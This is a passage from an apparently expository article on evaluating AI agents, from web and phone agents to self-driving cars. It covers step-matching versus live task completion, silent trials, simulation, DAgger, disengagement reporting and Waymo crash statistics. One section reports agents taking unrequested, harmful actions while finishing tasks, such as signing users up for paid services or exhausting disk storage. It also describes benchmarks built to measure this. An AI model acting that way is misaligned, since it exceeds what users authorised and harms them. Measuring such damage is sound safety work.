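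| Agent | Web steps matched | Live web tasks completed | Phone steps matched | Phone tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.5% | 15.8% | 46.5% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 24.3% | 57.0% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.1% | 29.7% | 57.5% | 37.4% |
| GUI-Libra-3B | 42.7% | 21.3% | 57.3% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 44.9% | 13.5% | 49.0% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 47.0% | 29.7% | 61.3% | 48.7% |
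| GUI-Libra-8B | 50.5% | 28.0% | 64.3% | 42.6% |

Qwen2.5-VL-32B matched more of the logged web steps than GPT-4o did but completed little more than half as many tasks. On phones, GPT-4o and GUI-Libra-3B matched almost the same share of logged steps, but GPT-4o completed far more tasks. Much stronger agents have appeared since, so the completion rates are out of date, but the mismatch between the two scores doesn't depend on the rates being current.

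Across the 13 agents with both web scores, the rank correlation is 0.57, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.85. Leaving out the three GPT systems raises it to 0.82, so the correlation depends on which systems are compared, as it does in driving.

Logged scores agreed better with performance within a single training programme. Yang and colleagues compared saved versions of their own agents on phone tasks. The correlation between steps matched and tasks completed was 0.89 when a penalty kept the agents close to the version that had learned from demonstrations, and 0.63 without the penalty.

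### Valid steps marked wrong, and matching steps that lead nowhere

A formula from the same paper shows how a step score can be too low or too high. Let M be the share of steps on which the agent matches the person, and v the share on which it does something different but equally valid. Then 1 − M − v is the share of invalid steps. Suppose a run can fail only if it contains at least one invalid step. Over T steps:

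completion rate ≥ 1 − T × C × (1 − M − v)

C, the coverage factor from the section on compounding error, is the largest factor by which any situation can be more common under the agent than in the log.

Two agents can have the same step score of 60 percent on a ten-step task with C = 1, yet differ in how reliably they complete it. If 39 of the 40 unmatched percentage points are valid alternatives and only one is mistakes, the agent completes at least 90 percent of its runs. If all 40 are mistakes, the formula doesn't guarantee any minimum completion rate.

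Valid alternatives to the logged action are common. *Act2Intention* (2026) gives the example of an agent that uses the phone's own back button when the person used the one inside the app. *ScribeAgent* (2024) notes that Mind2Web can mark a click as wrong because it landed on a part of the labelled item instead of its outer frame. The log may also be wrong. Yang and colleagues estimated that about 20 percent of the labels in AndroidControl, a phone dataset, contained errors, and they corrected the labels before running their tests.

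The live results confirm that many mismatches do no harm. GUI-Libra-8B matches 50.5 percent of web steps. If mismatches were independent and each one made the task fail, it would complete about one in 2,000 of the Online-Mind2Web tasks that took people at least 11 steps. It completed between 10 and 29 percent of them, depending on the judge.

Step matching gives too high a score to an agent that can't recover from its own mistakes. One wrong click may open a page that no person visited during the recording. In a live run, the agent has to find its way back, but in step matching it loses one mark and continues from the next recorded screen. C is infinite when the agent reaches a page that no person visited, so the formula gives no guarantee in that case.

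*ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older adults, partly addresses the problem by recording several valid ways to do each task and merging them into one map of screens. The agent succeeds if it follows any route on the map to the end and then declares the task finished. As a result, fewer valid steps are marked wrong, but a route that nobody recorded still counts as a failure.

Live completion rates also contain errors. Two AI judges assessed the web runs in *GUI-Libra*, and for GUI-Libra-8B one counted 19.3 percent as successful and the other 36.7 percent. The table shows the average. The software around a model also affects its completion rate. GPT-5 completed 29.7 percent of Online-Mind2Web tasks in *GUI-Libra* and 42.3 percent in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which used a different set-up.

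### Harm on the way to a finished task

An agent can complete a task and still cause harm. For example, it might book the right flight but also sign the user up for a paid service. Step matching seldom reveals this because it tests the agent's choices without carrying them out.

Several projects from 2026 measure such damage directly:

- *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) adds checks for side effects to some of its long computer tasks. It found that capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, often caused harm while making progress. One agent used up all the remaining storage, which could have crashed the computer.
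- *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) lists the changes an agent may make and counts every other change as damage, even in successful runs.
- *SEAM* (2026) gives each task that invites a harmful action a harmless twin, and reports harmful actions and completion of the twins separately. An agent therefore can't look safe merely by being unable to do anything.
- *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an automatic judge that makes a separate pass through each run to look for unrequested effects, and nearly always fails a run that has them.

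A search found no studies that compare these harms with step-by-step human agreement, so it is unknown whether agents that match people more closely do less damage. An assessor therefore has to count unauthorised changes in runs where the agent's actions take effect.

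## Letting the agent act in simulation and under supervision

Engineers can test an agent before they let it act alone. In shadow running, its actions have no effect; in simulation, they affect a simulated world; and in a supervised trial, they affect the real one. Developers often simulate first because it takes few resources, but this section orders the tests by how much control the agent has over what happens next.

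### Shadow running in cars

Tesla calls its version "shadow mode". Driving features run in the background of customers' cars without moving the controls, the company explained in a letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International. The software works out what the car would have done and compares it with what the driver did, according to Axios' *How to train a self-driving car* (2019). The chief scientist of a Chinese developer told the trade site 42how that shadow mode can also check whether new functions work.

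Shadow running exposes the agent to new roads, new weather and, above all, more hazards. Tesla told Axios that it could test many millions of miles a day this way. If 0.03 percent of driving is difficult, as in Waymo's logs, each million miles includes about 300 difficult ones. But mileage doesn't measure safety, and several experts told Axios that a third party should assess each company's claims.

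The driver still controls the car, so comparing the policy's choices with hers measures agreement on new data. A policy whose small steering errors would take the car off course if it were driving can still match her closely all day, because she keeps the car centred.

### Silent trials in hospitals

Hospitals call the same procedure a silent trial. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes it as running a fixed version of an AI system on live clinical data while clinicians can't see its predictions. The paper cites a review that found 75 such evaluations in 16 countries. A silent trial can catch faults that tests on old records miss, such as software failing to find eligible patients or delivering a result too late to use.

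A model for reading babies' kidney ultrasounds shows how large such a fault can be. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, wanted to predict which swollen kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. They measured the model's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above a randomly chosen unobstructed one. It scored 0.90 on held-back records but 0.50, no better than guessing, in the silent trial, where it flagged all 523 kidneys as obstructed.

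The model scored lower in the silent trial mainly because its training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the score rose to 0.85. The patients in the trial were also younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The researchers had found the JPEG fix by experimenting on the trial data, so they retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 other kidneys, where it scored 0.91.

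Smaller drops are more typical. *DEPLOYR*, a system for running models inside a hospital's electronic records, silently tested 12 models that predict laboratory results. Their AUROC was generally several percentage points lower than on past data, possibly in part because some information in the stored records wasn't available when the models made their predictions. *DEPLOYR* recommends using the silent-trial figures to make the final decision about whether to deploy a model.

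Even a perfect silent trial can leave open whether a model helps patients. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery for it, so their score partly measures agreement with the surgeons. It can't show whether children would do better if surgeons saw the predictions. *AI as an intervention* argues that developers should evaluate clinical AI as a treatment and judge it by patients' outcomes. That requires a trial in which clinicians use it.

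Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) went on to run such a study in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, although they measured the work of research staff, not patients' health. Their system looks for side effects of cancer immunotherapy in clinical notes. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the system misses real events or reports false ones. It scored 0.92 for detecting current events in past notes, and between 0.72 and 0.79 over three months of silent running. These results aren't directly comparable because the second range also covers judgements of severity, cause and certainty.

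Seventeen staff then reviewed notes with and without the system's help. With help, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds, and agreement between reviewers on current severity (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85. Accuracy improved much less clearly. The odds of getting every label right rose by 45 percent, but the interval almost included no change. Of the 14 reviewers whose overall accuracy on severity grades changed, eight moved in one direction and six in the other.

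People who see the same suggestion tend to converge on it, whether or not it is right. So an engineer who wants to use human decisions to check the agent has to collect them before the humans see its answers.

### One cut-in, replayed and reactive

Simulation lets the agent's actions change the situations it faces next, but only to the extent that the simulated world responds to them. In *replayed traffic*, the other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the agent does, while in *reactive traffic*, a model controls how they respond to the agent.

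Suppose an agent is driving at 25 metres per second and moves into the next lane, 20 metres ahead of a car doing 30. In the recording, the human waited for that car to pass, so the car never slowed down. In replay, the car repeats its recorded motion, closing the gap at 5 metres per second and hitting the agent after four seconds.

In a reactive simulation, the driver behind notices after one second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The gap shrinks by 5 metres before the braking starts and by another 5² / (2 × 2) = 6.25 metres before the speeds match. That leaves 8.75 metres, so the agent passes.

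| Car behind | Result |
|---|---|
| Replayed, never brakes | Crash after 4 seconds |
| Reacts after 1 second | 8.75 metres to spare |
| Reacts after 3 seconds | Crash after 4.4 seconds |

The pass depends on how quickly the other driver is assumed to react. With this braking, the cars collide if the driver takes longer than 2.75 seconds, so a simulator whose drivers always react in one second will never produce that crash.

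Replay can also make a dangerous move look safe. Suppose that in another recording the human did cut in, after signalling for several seconds, and the driver behind was ready and braked one second after the cut-in. The agent makes the same move without signalling. The replayed car still brakes after one second, leaving a gap of 8.75 metres, but a real driver with no warning might brake only after three seconds and hit the agent.

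Zhao and colleagues compared planners over longer and longer drives on *BridgeSim*, a platform that offers replayed traffic, cars that follow a simple rule for keeping their distance, and adversarial cars for stress tests. The adversarial cars help find faults, but the crash rate against them is a poor guide to the rate on a road, where adversarial driving is much rarer.

### Checking the simulator against real runs

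A reactive simulator needs models of other drivers, and these are often imitation agents with the weaknesses described in earlier sections. In *Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models*, Bitzer, Cimurs and colleagues tested several of these models on German motorway entries and exits. They let each model drive all the cars for ten seconds, then compared the simulated traffic with drone recordings of real traffic there. The last column shows how far the simulated pattern of accelerations differs from the real one, where zero is a perfect match.

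| Model of other drivers | Collisions | Left the road | Average distance from recorded path | Acceleration mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 0.80% | 0% | 5.31 m | 17.64 |
| Behaviour cloning | 2.67% | 6.42% | 2.22 m | 8.02 |
| Trained in simulation | 0.39% | 0.59% | 0.93 m | 0.86 |
| Same, with collision penalty | 0.17% | 2.28% | 1.47 m | 2.35 |

Simulated drivers trained by behaviour cloning collided and left the road most often. In a safety test, they would cause many crashes that weren't the agent's fault. Training the models in simulation prevented most of these failures. Adding a penalty for collisions then more than halved the remaining crashes but made the traffic less realistic on the other three measures. Simulated drivers that have learned to avoid every collision may also make way for an agent that real drivers would hit, so a low collision rate isn't enough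 reason to trust a simulator.

The agent's handling of sensor input needs a separate check, because simulated images can cause errors even when the traffic is realistic. Zhao and colleagues isolated this effect by keeping the movements in each scene fixed and changing only the source of the images. The planners' paths became much less accurate with unfamiliar images, and adapting the planners' image processing recovered much of the lost accuracy. An engineer can run the same test by feeding the agent real footage of a drive and a simulated version of it, then comparing the paths it plans.

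Neither check shows how people respond to the agent, since the recordings contain only people responding to each other. The engineer needs real runs to measure that. They could take 100 merges from a supervised trial, start the simulator from the same positions and speeds, and let the agent drive each merge again. If the car behind braked hard in 12 of the real merges but only 4 of the simulated ones, the simulated risk is probably too low. The engineer should make this comparison on merges that nobody used to tune the simulator and repeat it when the agent moves to a new kind of road, so in practice simulation and supervised trials have to alternate.

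### Pushing the agent off the human's path

A perturbation test starts the agent slightly away from where a human would be and checks whether it returns. This tests the agent in some of the situations missing from the log, as comma.ai did with its offset starts.

An agent may return from a push of 20 centimetres but not from one of 60, so the engineer can find the largest push from which it reliably recovers and compare that with how far it strays in ordinary simulated runs. An agent that recovers from 80 centimetres has some margin if it rarely strays more than 30, but very little if it often strays 70. The tests should also vary the agent's heading and speed, and include cases where another car blocks the direct way back.

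The engineer chooses these starting points, so the share of successful recoveries doesn't measure the failure rate in normal driving, and the 3/n rule doesn't apply to it. A push also omits the history that would have led to the same position. An agent that has drifted for five seconds has received five seconds of unusual images, whereas one just moved by the engineer may have a normal history or none. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* (Karkus, Igl and colleagues, 2025), a survey of training methods, similarly distinguishes disturbing a human's demonstrations from letting the policy drive. The distinction matters because, in the junction experiments in *LaWanle*, practice at recovering from pushes didn't improve ordinary turns.

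### Asking an expert about the situations the agent reached

The alternative to guessing where an agent will go is to let it go there and ask an expert what they would have done. Ross and colleagues turned this into a training method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy on the recording.
2. Run the current policy and record every situation it reaches.
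3. Ask the expert which action they would take in each of those situations.
4. Add these labels to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on the total.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a bad turn sends the kart over the edge. Extra laps by the human expert didn't help ordinary behaviour cloning, because the laps were nearly all alike. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 labelled decisions per round. After five rounds the kart almost never fell, and after 15 it never fell.

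In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against one. A policy trained with DAgger also got stuck in the early rounds, but the expert labeled those moments, and the policy learned from the labels how to get free.

The method guarantees that at least one policy in the sequence will do nearly as well on the situations it encounters as the best available policy does on all the situations collected. That policy may not be the last one, which is why step 5 selects among them. The proof requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to the horizon, far more than the kart needed, and the guarantee doesn't help if no available policy can match the expert.

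For an assessor, the labels are useful even if nobody trains on them. Comparing them with what the agent did gives an agreement rate on the agent's own situations:

Σ d_agent(s) × match(s)

This is the first formula in this article with d_agent in place of d_human. Suppose the agent matches the expert on 99 percent of decisions in held-out expert laps. It then drives a new lap of 1,000 decisions, and the expert's labels match its actions on 940 of them. Its agreement rate in the situations it reaches itself is therefore 94 percent, and the error rate to use in the uTe limit is 6 percent.

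The agent must not have trained on the labels used to test it. After training on them, it might match 990 of the same 1,000, but only another lap would show whether it had improved. The expert must also not take any actions during the test. DAgger lets the expert take some actions in early rounds so that a weak policy doesn't waste the run, but the situations that arise then depend partly on the expert's actions. If the expert has a 1 percent chance of making each decision, the agent makes every decision in only about 37 percent of 100-decision runs.

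### Labelling without feeling the consequences

The labels can be poor when the task depends on feedback. A driver normally turns the wheel, notices the car respond, and eases off. When she labels a recording, the car follows the agent's steering, not hers. She may turn two degrees, see nothing happen, and turn four more, so the label records a swerve she would not have made if the car had responded. She also knows nothing will go wrong, so she may be bolder or more careful than on the road.

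An engineer can measure this labelling error by asking the driver to label recordings of her own drives. If her labels match what she did only 95 percent of the time, an agent that scores 94 percent may have lost more points to labelling errors than to its own mistakes. The problem is smaller when each decision is a separate choice. A clerk can label a file "reject" without feeling the result, if she sees everything the agent saw. The *Mario* experiment avoided the problem because its expert was a planning program that could calculate the consequences of each move.

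Another option is to let the driver take control when she disagrees. Her actions are then more natural because the car responds to them, but the rest of the run no longer shows where the agent's actions would have led.

### What a supervisor changes

A supervised trial involves real roads, patients or accounts, and other people respond to the agent as they would after deployment. But the supervisor changes the outcome by stepping in. If she takes the wheel whenever the car comes within half a metre of the kerb, the trial doesn't show what the agent would have done any closer. A supervisor who stepped in later would produce a different record from the same agent, which makes the takeover statistics in the next section harder to interpret.

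The supervisor may also be too slow. SAE's *End Public 'Shadow' Driving!* (2019), an opinion article by an engineer, disputes that a person watching an automated car can react fast enough to prevent harm. The article uses "shadow driving" to mean supervised driving, in which the system does control the car. If a supervisor needs two seconds to notice a fault and respond, a car moving at 25 metres per second travels 50 metres in that time. Supervision is a strong safeguard only when the supervisor has time to correct a mistake before it causes harm.

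Supervision is much simpler when review comes after the agent has finished. *READY or Not* (2026) describes an agent that answers audit questions from a patient's record and states how confident it is. A rule then accepts the answer or sends it to a person. Changing the rule doesn't change what the agent did, so an assessor can run the agent once, have people check every answer, and calculate how many errors each confidence cut-off would let through. This doesn't work for a car, because taking over earlier changes what happens next.

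### Starting, widening and stopping a trial

A trial should start only after a fixed version of the agent has passed the earlier tests, using thresholds set in advance. For orthopaedic AI, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) requires checks on different groups of patients during the silent stage, and stress tests on difficult images, such as scans distorted by metal implants, before the next stage. An engineer running a car trial should also measure how quickly supervisors take over when a fault occurs without warning, and begin on roads where they can respond in time.

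A developer's own readiness score is hard to use as a starting criterion. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that the truck software company PlusAI put its "Safety Case Readiness" at 93.4 percent in the first half of 2026, ahead of a driverless launch planned for 2027. Such a score isn't a failure rate, and an assessor would need to know what the other 6.6 percent contains.

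To widen a trial, the lower limit on performance should clear the threshold, since the average can look good after only a few lucky runs. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) applies this rule before it lets a hospital accept an agent's answers without review. It uses the one-sided 95 percent Wilson bound, where p is the share of n answers that were correct and z = 1.645:

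lower limit = [p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If the hospital required a lower limit of at least 95 percent, an agent with 196 correct answers out of 200 would pass, with a lower limit of 95.6 percent. An agent with 194 would fail because its lower limit is 94.3 percent, even though it answered 97 percent correctly. According to the paper, one hospital can't simply adopt another's threshold.

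Widening one thing at a time, such as the speed, the type of road or the share of cases, is safer because the earlier results don't cover the new conditions. The number of attempts also needs a limit, because an unsafe agent with a 5 percent chance of passing one batch of runs has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten independent batches.

The team should write the stopping rules before the first run, when nobody has a result to defend. One severe injury, or one occasion when the supervisor couldn't regain control, should be enough to pause the trial. Less serious events need a limit on how many are allowed. For example, the team might tolerate a minor collision in 1 percent of runs. If that were the true rate, three or more collisions in the first 50 runs would happen only about 1.4 percent of the time, so the third collision is a good reason to stop.

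Stopping can also mean going back a stage. The hospital procedure monitors errors among accepted answers and returns to full human review if they rise. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) recommends planning for such a return and logging every time a clinician overrides the agent or the agent declines to act. In June 2026, Walford reported that Waymo had taken its robotaxis off freeways, without ending the service, because some had entered construction zones.

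## Reading disengagement and crash records

Public-road driving records include takeovers when a supervisor is present and crashes when the car is driverless. Both kinds of record cover situations that the agent's own driving helped create. But the number of takeovers depends on the supervisor as well as the agent, and crashes are so rare that estimating their rate requires a very large number of miles.

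### What California counted

California has collected takeover records since 2014. The former rule, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as the technology switching off after it detected a failure, or the test driver having to take control immediately for safe operation. For a car with nobody in the driving seat, it meant a deactivation needed for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public. Every company with a testing permit had to report to the state each year the circumstances of each disengagement, who or what started it, and how many miles each car drove.

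The companies therefore had to judge for themselves when safety "required" a takeover. Even California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has described the rule more broadly than its text. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the regulations that replace the rule says that companies had to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. That would include a driver taking over to avoid an awkward lane change, which a company following the narrower text might not report.

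According to the latest figures, released in February 2026, test cars covered more than 9 million miles on California's public roads in the year to 30 November 2025 (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*, 2026). That is about twice the 4,498,066 miles, including 552,895 without a safety driver, in California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). The totals exclude simulation, testing in other states, and systems below Level 3 on the industry's scale, which need a person to watch the road constantly. They also exclude commercial service under a deployment permit, so a company can stop reporting disengagements for a service when its cars begin to carry the public.

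The department warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. Comparing one company's results across years is also difficult. Consumer Watchdog, an American campaign group, used the data to criticise Nuro, which is working with Uber on a robotaxi service. Nuro averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 but only 646 in 2025, so its disengagement rate roughly tripled. Its software may have got worse, but Nuro may also have moved to harder streets or told its drivers to take over sooner. The two averages are consistent with all three explanations.

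California adopted new autonomous vehicle regulations on 28 April 2026. Some provisions took effect at once and others were to follow in the coming months, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department said it dropped disengagement reporting because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies will instead report system failures, driverless cars that get stuck, hard braking, crashes and miles driven. The version the department proposed in February defined hard braking as losing at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour) while slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, and counted it only on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

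A takeover now counts as a system failure only if the test driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. This removes many harmless takeovers from the record but could also remove some important ones. The policy in the brake-light example has no broken part, so if the test driver takes over just before the car reaches a pedestrian, the company might argue that nothing malfunctioned. The hard-braking rule would cover the event only if the car slowed sharply enough on a fast enough road.

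### One system, two supervisors

Suppose a driving system creates 10 hazards in every 100,000 miles, and two supervisors each watch it for that distance. The cautious supervisor takes over 50 times, including once for each of the 10 hazards. The lax one takes over five times, all for real hazards, but misses the other five.

| | Takeovers | Miles per takeover | Hazards caught | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
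| Cautious supervisor | 50 | 2,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Lax supervisor | 5 | 20,000 | 5 | 5 |

The lax supervisor's operation looks ten times better by miles per takeover, but it exposes other road users to five hazards that the cautious supervisor would have prevented. The system is the same in both cases, and if it drove alone, it would create 10 hazards, a number that neither takeover count reveals. In symbols, let h be the number of hazards, c the share the supervisor catches, and u the number of unnecessary takeovers:

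takeovers = c × h + u

missed hazards = (1 − c) × h

The report contains only the left side of the first line. A company can lower that value by improving the system, which reduces h, or by telling supervisors to wait longer, which reduces u and probably c.

An assessor can estimate h more closely with more information than the count. Reviewers can judge from the recordings which takeovers were necessary, and staged faults can show what share of hazards a supervisor tends to catch. If the lax supervisor caught 10 of 20 staged faults, c is about one half, and the five real hazards caught suggest a total of about 10. With only 20 staged faults, the 95 percent interval for c runs from 27 to 73 percent, which puts h between about 7 and 18. The method also assumes that the staged faults are as easy to notice as the real ones.

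Researchers recognised the weaknesses of the California data early. In *Autonomous Vehicles' Disengagements*, Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018) combined the companies' reports from 2014 to 2017 to examine how far cars drove between disengagements and what triggered them. They also found several shortcomings in the reporting rules. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018) counted 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents in 1,116,605 miles, or about 127 disengagements per accident. They traced 64 percent of the disengagements to the machine-learning systems used for perception and decision-making.

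Banerjee and colleagues also calculated that the cars had 15 to 4,000 times as many accidents per mile as human drivers, depending on the manufacturer. The cars were early prototypes, and the accident records aren't directly comparable because test companies had to report minor contacts that most drivers would never report to the police.

### Simulating what the takeover prevented

A takeover stops the run just when its outcome would be most informative. Waymo's answer was to finish the run in simulation:

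1. Engineers take the positions and speeds of everyone on the road at the moment of the takeover.
2. They let the driving software continue from there as if the supervisor had done nothing.
3. A model supplies the reactions of the other road users.
4. The engineers record whether anyone would have collided and estimate how serious the injuries would have been.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven in the Phoenix area with a trained operator in the driving seat, and another 65,000 with nobody in it. It reports 47 contacts of any kind with another road user or object. Of these, 18 happened on the road and 29 occurred only in simulations of what would have followed if the operator had not taken over. A crash record alone would have left out those 29, or 62 percent of the total.

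Adding the real and simulated events can correct for differences between supervisors. A perfect simulator would show that 10 of the cautious supervisor's 50 takeovers prevented a hazard. For the lax supervisor, it would show five prevented hazards, and the other five hazards would already be in the road record, so the total is 10 in both cases.

Simulation results depend on how quickly the company assumes other drivers react, as in the earlier cut-in example. A company that assumes alert drivers will count fewer prevented crashes, so an assessor should ask for the total under slower reactions too. The company also has to run the same software version that was in the car and simulate every takeover, including those its staff thought were harmless.

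If a cyclist swerved in time to prevent a crash in one of the five hazards the lax supervisor missed, that hazard appears in neither the takeovers nor the crashes. Unless the company searches its recordings for such near misses, the total will again look better under the less attentive supervisor.

### How many miles without a supervisor

Once the supervisor is gone, a crash count describes the agent's own driving. The difficulty is then the number of miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the policy institute RAND, worked out how far cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than people do. They used the American rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, showing a lower rate with 95 percent confidence takes:

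3 / (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. The US rate for 2024 was about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the required distance to 250 million miles. One death, whoever caused it, would raise it to about 395 million, and two would raise it to about 525 million.

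Measuring the fatality rate to within 20 percent takes much longer. The fleet would have to be involved in about 96 deaths, because 1.96 / √96 is 0.2. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, that means driving 8 billion miles.

Less severe crashes are more common, so a comparison based on them takes fewer miles. The first three rates below are the ones Waymo uses for human drivers in the cities where it operates, and the last is the national rate for all roads.

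| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with none |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.012 | 250 million |

A low rate of minor injuries is good evidence about minor injuries, but an agent could avoid most small collisions and still make a rare mistake at high speed. An assessor who relies on the upper rows has to assume that deaths in the agent's crashes fall roughly in line with injuries.

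California's new regulations require 50,000 miles of testing for a light vehicle with a safety driver, and another 50,000 without one, before a company can apply for commercial deployment. Driving 50,000 miles without an injury would show only that the injury rate is probably below 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in the table, so the mileage alone would identify only an extremely dangerous car. The requirement still makes sense as a minimum amount of experience, and the company must also submit a structured argument for the system's safety.

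### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo is the only company in the West with enough driverless miles for a detailed comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent below the human benchmark of 3.77. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95 percent less frequent.

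The second reduction is based on very few events. The percentages imply that Waymo's cars were in three such crashes, where human drivers would have been in about 58. The 95 percent interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 percent, which is large even at the lower end. This range does not account for error in the human figure.

Waymo builds the human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same cities, leaving out freeways. It then makes two adjustments:

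- **Unreported crashes.** Federal researchers estimate that people fail to report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82.
- **Where the cars drive.** Robotaxis spend more time in some districts than in others, so Waymo gives more weight to the crash rates of the districts it uses most. The adjusted human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's own rate differs little between the two cities.

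Neither adjustment could produce the whole difference. Waymo's combined rate would be 66 percent below even the Phoenix benchmark, the lowest of the five.

Crash records include both cars in a collision, regardless of who was at fault. Of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions. Waymo's advantage was smaller for these than for any other common crash type. At intersections, it had 15 crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404. Waymo can do a great deal to avoid hitting others at an intersection, but less to stop a driver behind from hitting it.

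### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers in four cities. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it reports that the driverless cars were in 68 percent fewer crashes per mile, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

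The crash rate depended heavily on which crashes the researchers counted. US regulators require companies to report any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury, while police records leave out many minor collisions. The researchers started with 736 reports involving Waymo vehicles and judged only 22 percent of them serious enough for a police report, according to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. Of those, 64 happened in autonomous mode. Dividing all 736 reports by 50 million miles would give nearly 15 crashes per million miles and suggest that the cars were far worse than human drivers.

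The two analyses found nearly the same reduction in injuries, 82 percent in Waymo's data and 81 percent in the IIHS study, which Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports. Their results differ much more by city when the IIHS figures include minor crashes.

| City | Injury crashes, Waymo's analysis | Police-reportable crashes, IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
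| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

The Austin figure comes from a small sample. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that San Francisco's smaller reduction may reflect inconsistency over which crashes count as police-reportable. If the police in one city record few minor collisions, the human crash rate there will look too low, making the robotaxis' advantage look too small. The columns also measure different outcomes, and Waymo's analysis covers more miles, so the table doesn't show that either San Francisco figure is wrong.

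The IIHS study's analysis is independent, but some of its data comes from the companies, which write the federal reports on their own crashes. The researchers also had to read the crash descriptions and decide which crashes a person would have reported. That becomes impractical as fleets grow, which is one reason the institute wants better federal data.

Another criticism is that the human safety bar is "way too low", as a Streetsblog USA headline put it. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and a regulator could reasonably ask a machine to match a sober, attentive driver in a modern car. On Waymo's figures, sober, attentive drivers in modern cars would need to have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than average to match its rate. No benchmark in these comparisons measures that group directly, so it isn't clear how much of Waymo's advantage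 would remain against such drivers.

Some researchers compare the circumstances of crashes, which doesn't require mileage data. In *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (2024), Abdel-Aty and Ding used records from California and elsewhere and found that automated vehicles had about twice the odds of a crash while turning, and five times the odds at dawn or dusk, as human-driven vehicles. This helps identify weak points, but a system that prevented nearly every other type of crash would also show a high share of turning crashes, even if it turned more safely than people do.

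There is much less evidence about operators other than Waymo. The IIHS results apply only to the Waymo vehicles in the study, and Nuro's disengagement rate is weak evidence of how its cars would perform unsupervised. A single event can also reveal a fault that did not appear in a short record of ordinary driving. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, and human driving logs would contain almost no examples of a collision like this.

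### Recalls and investigations

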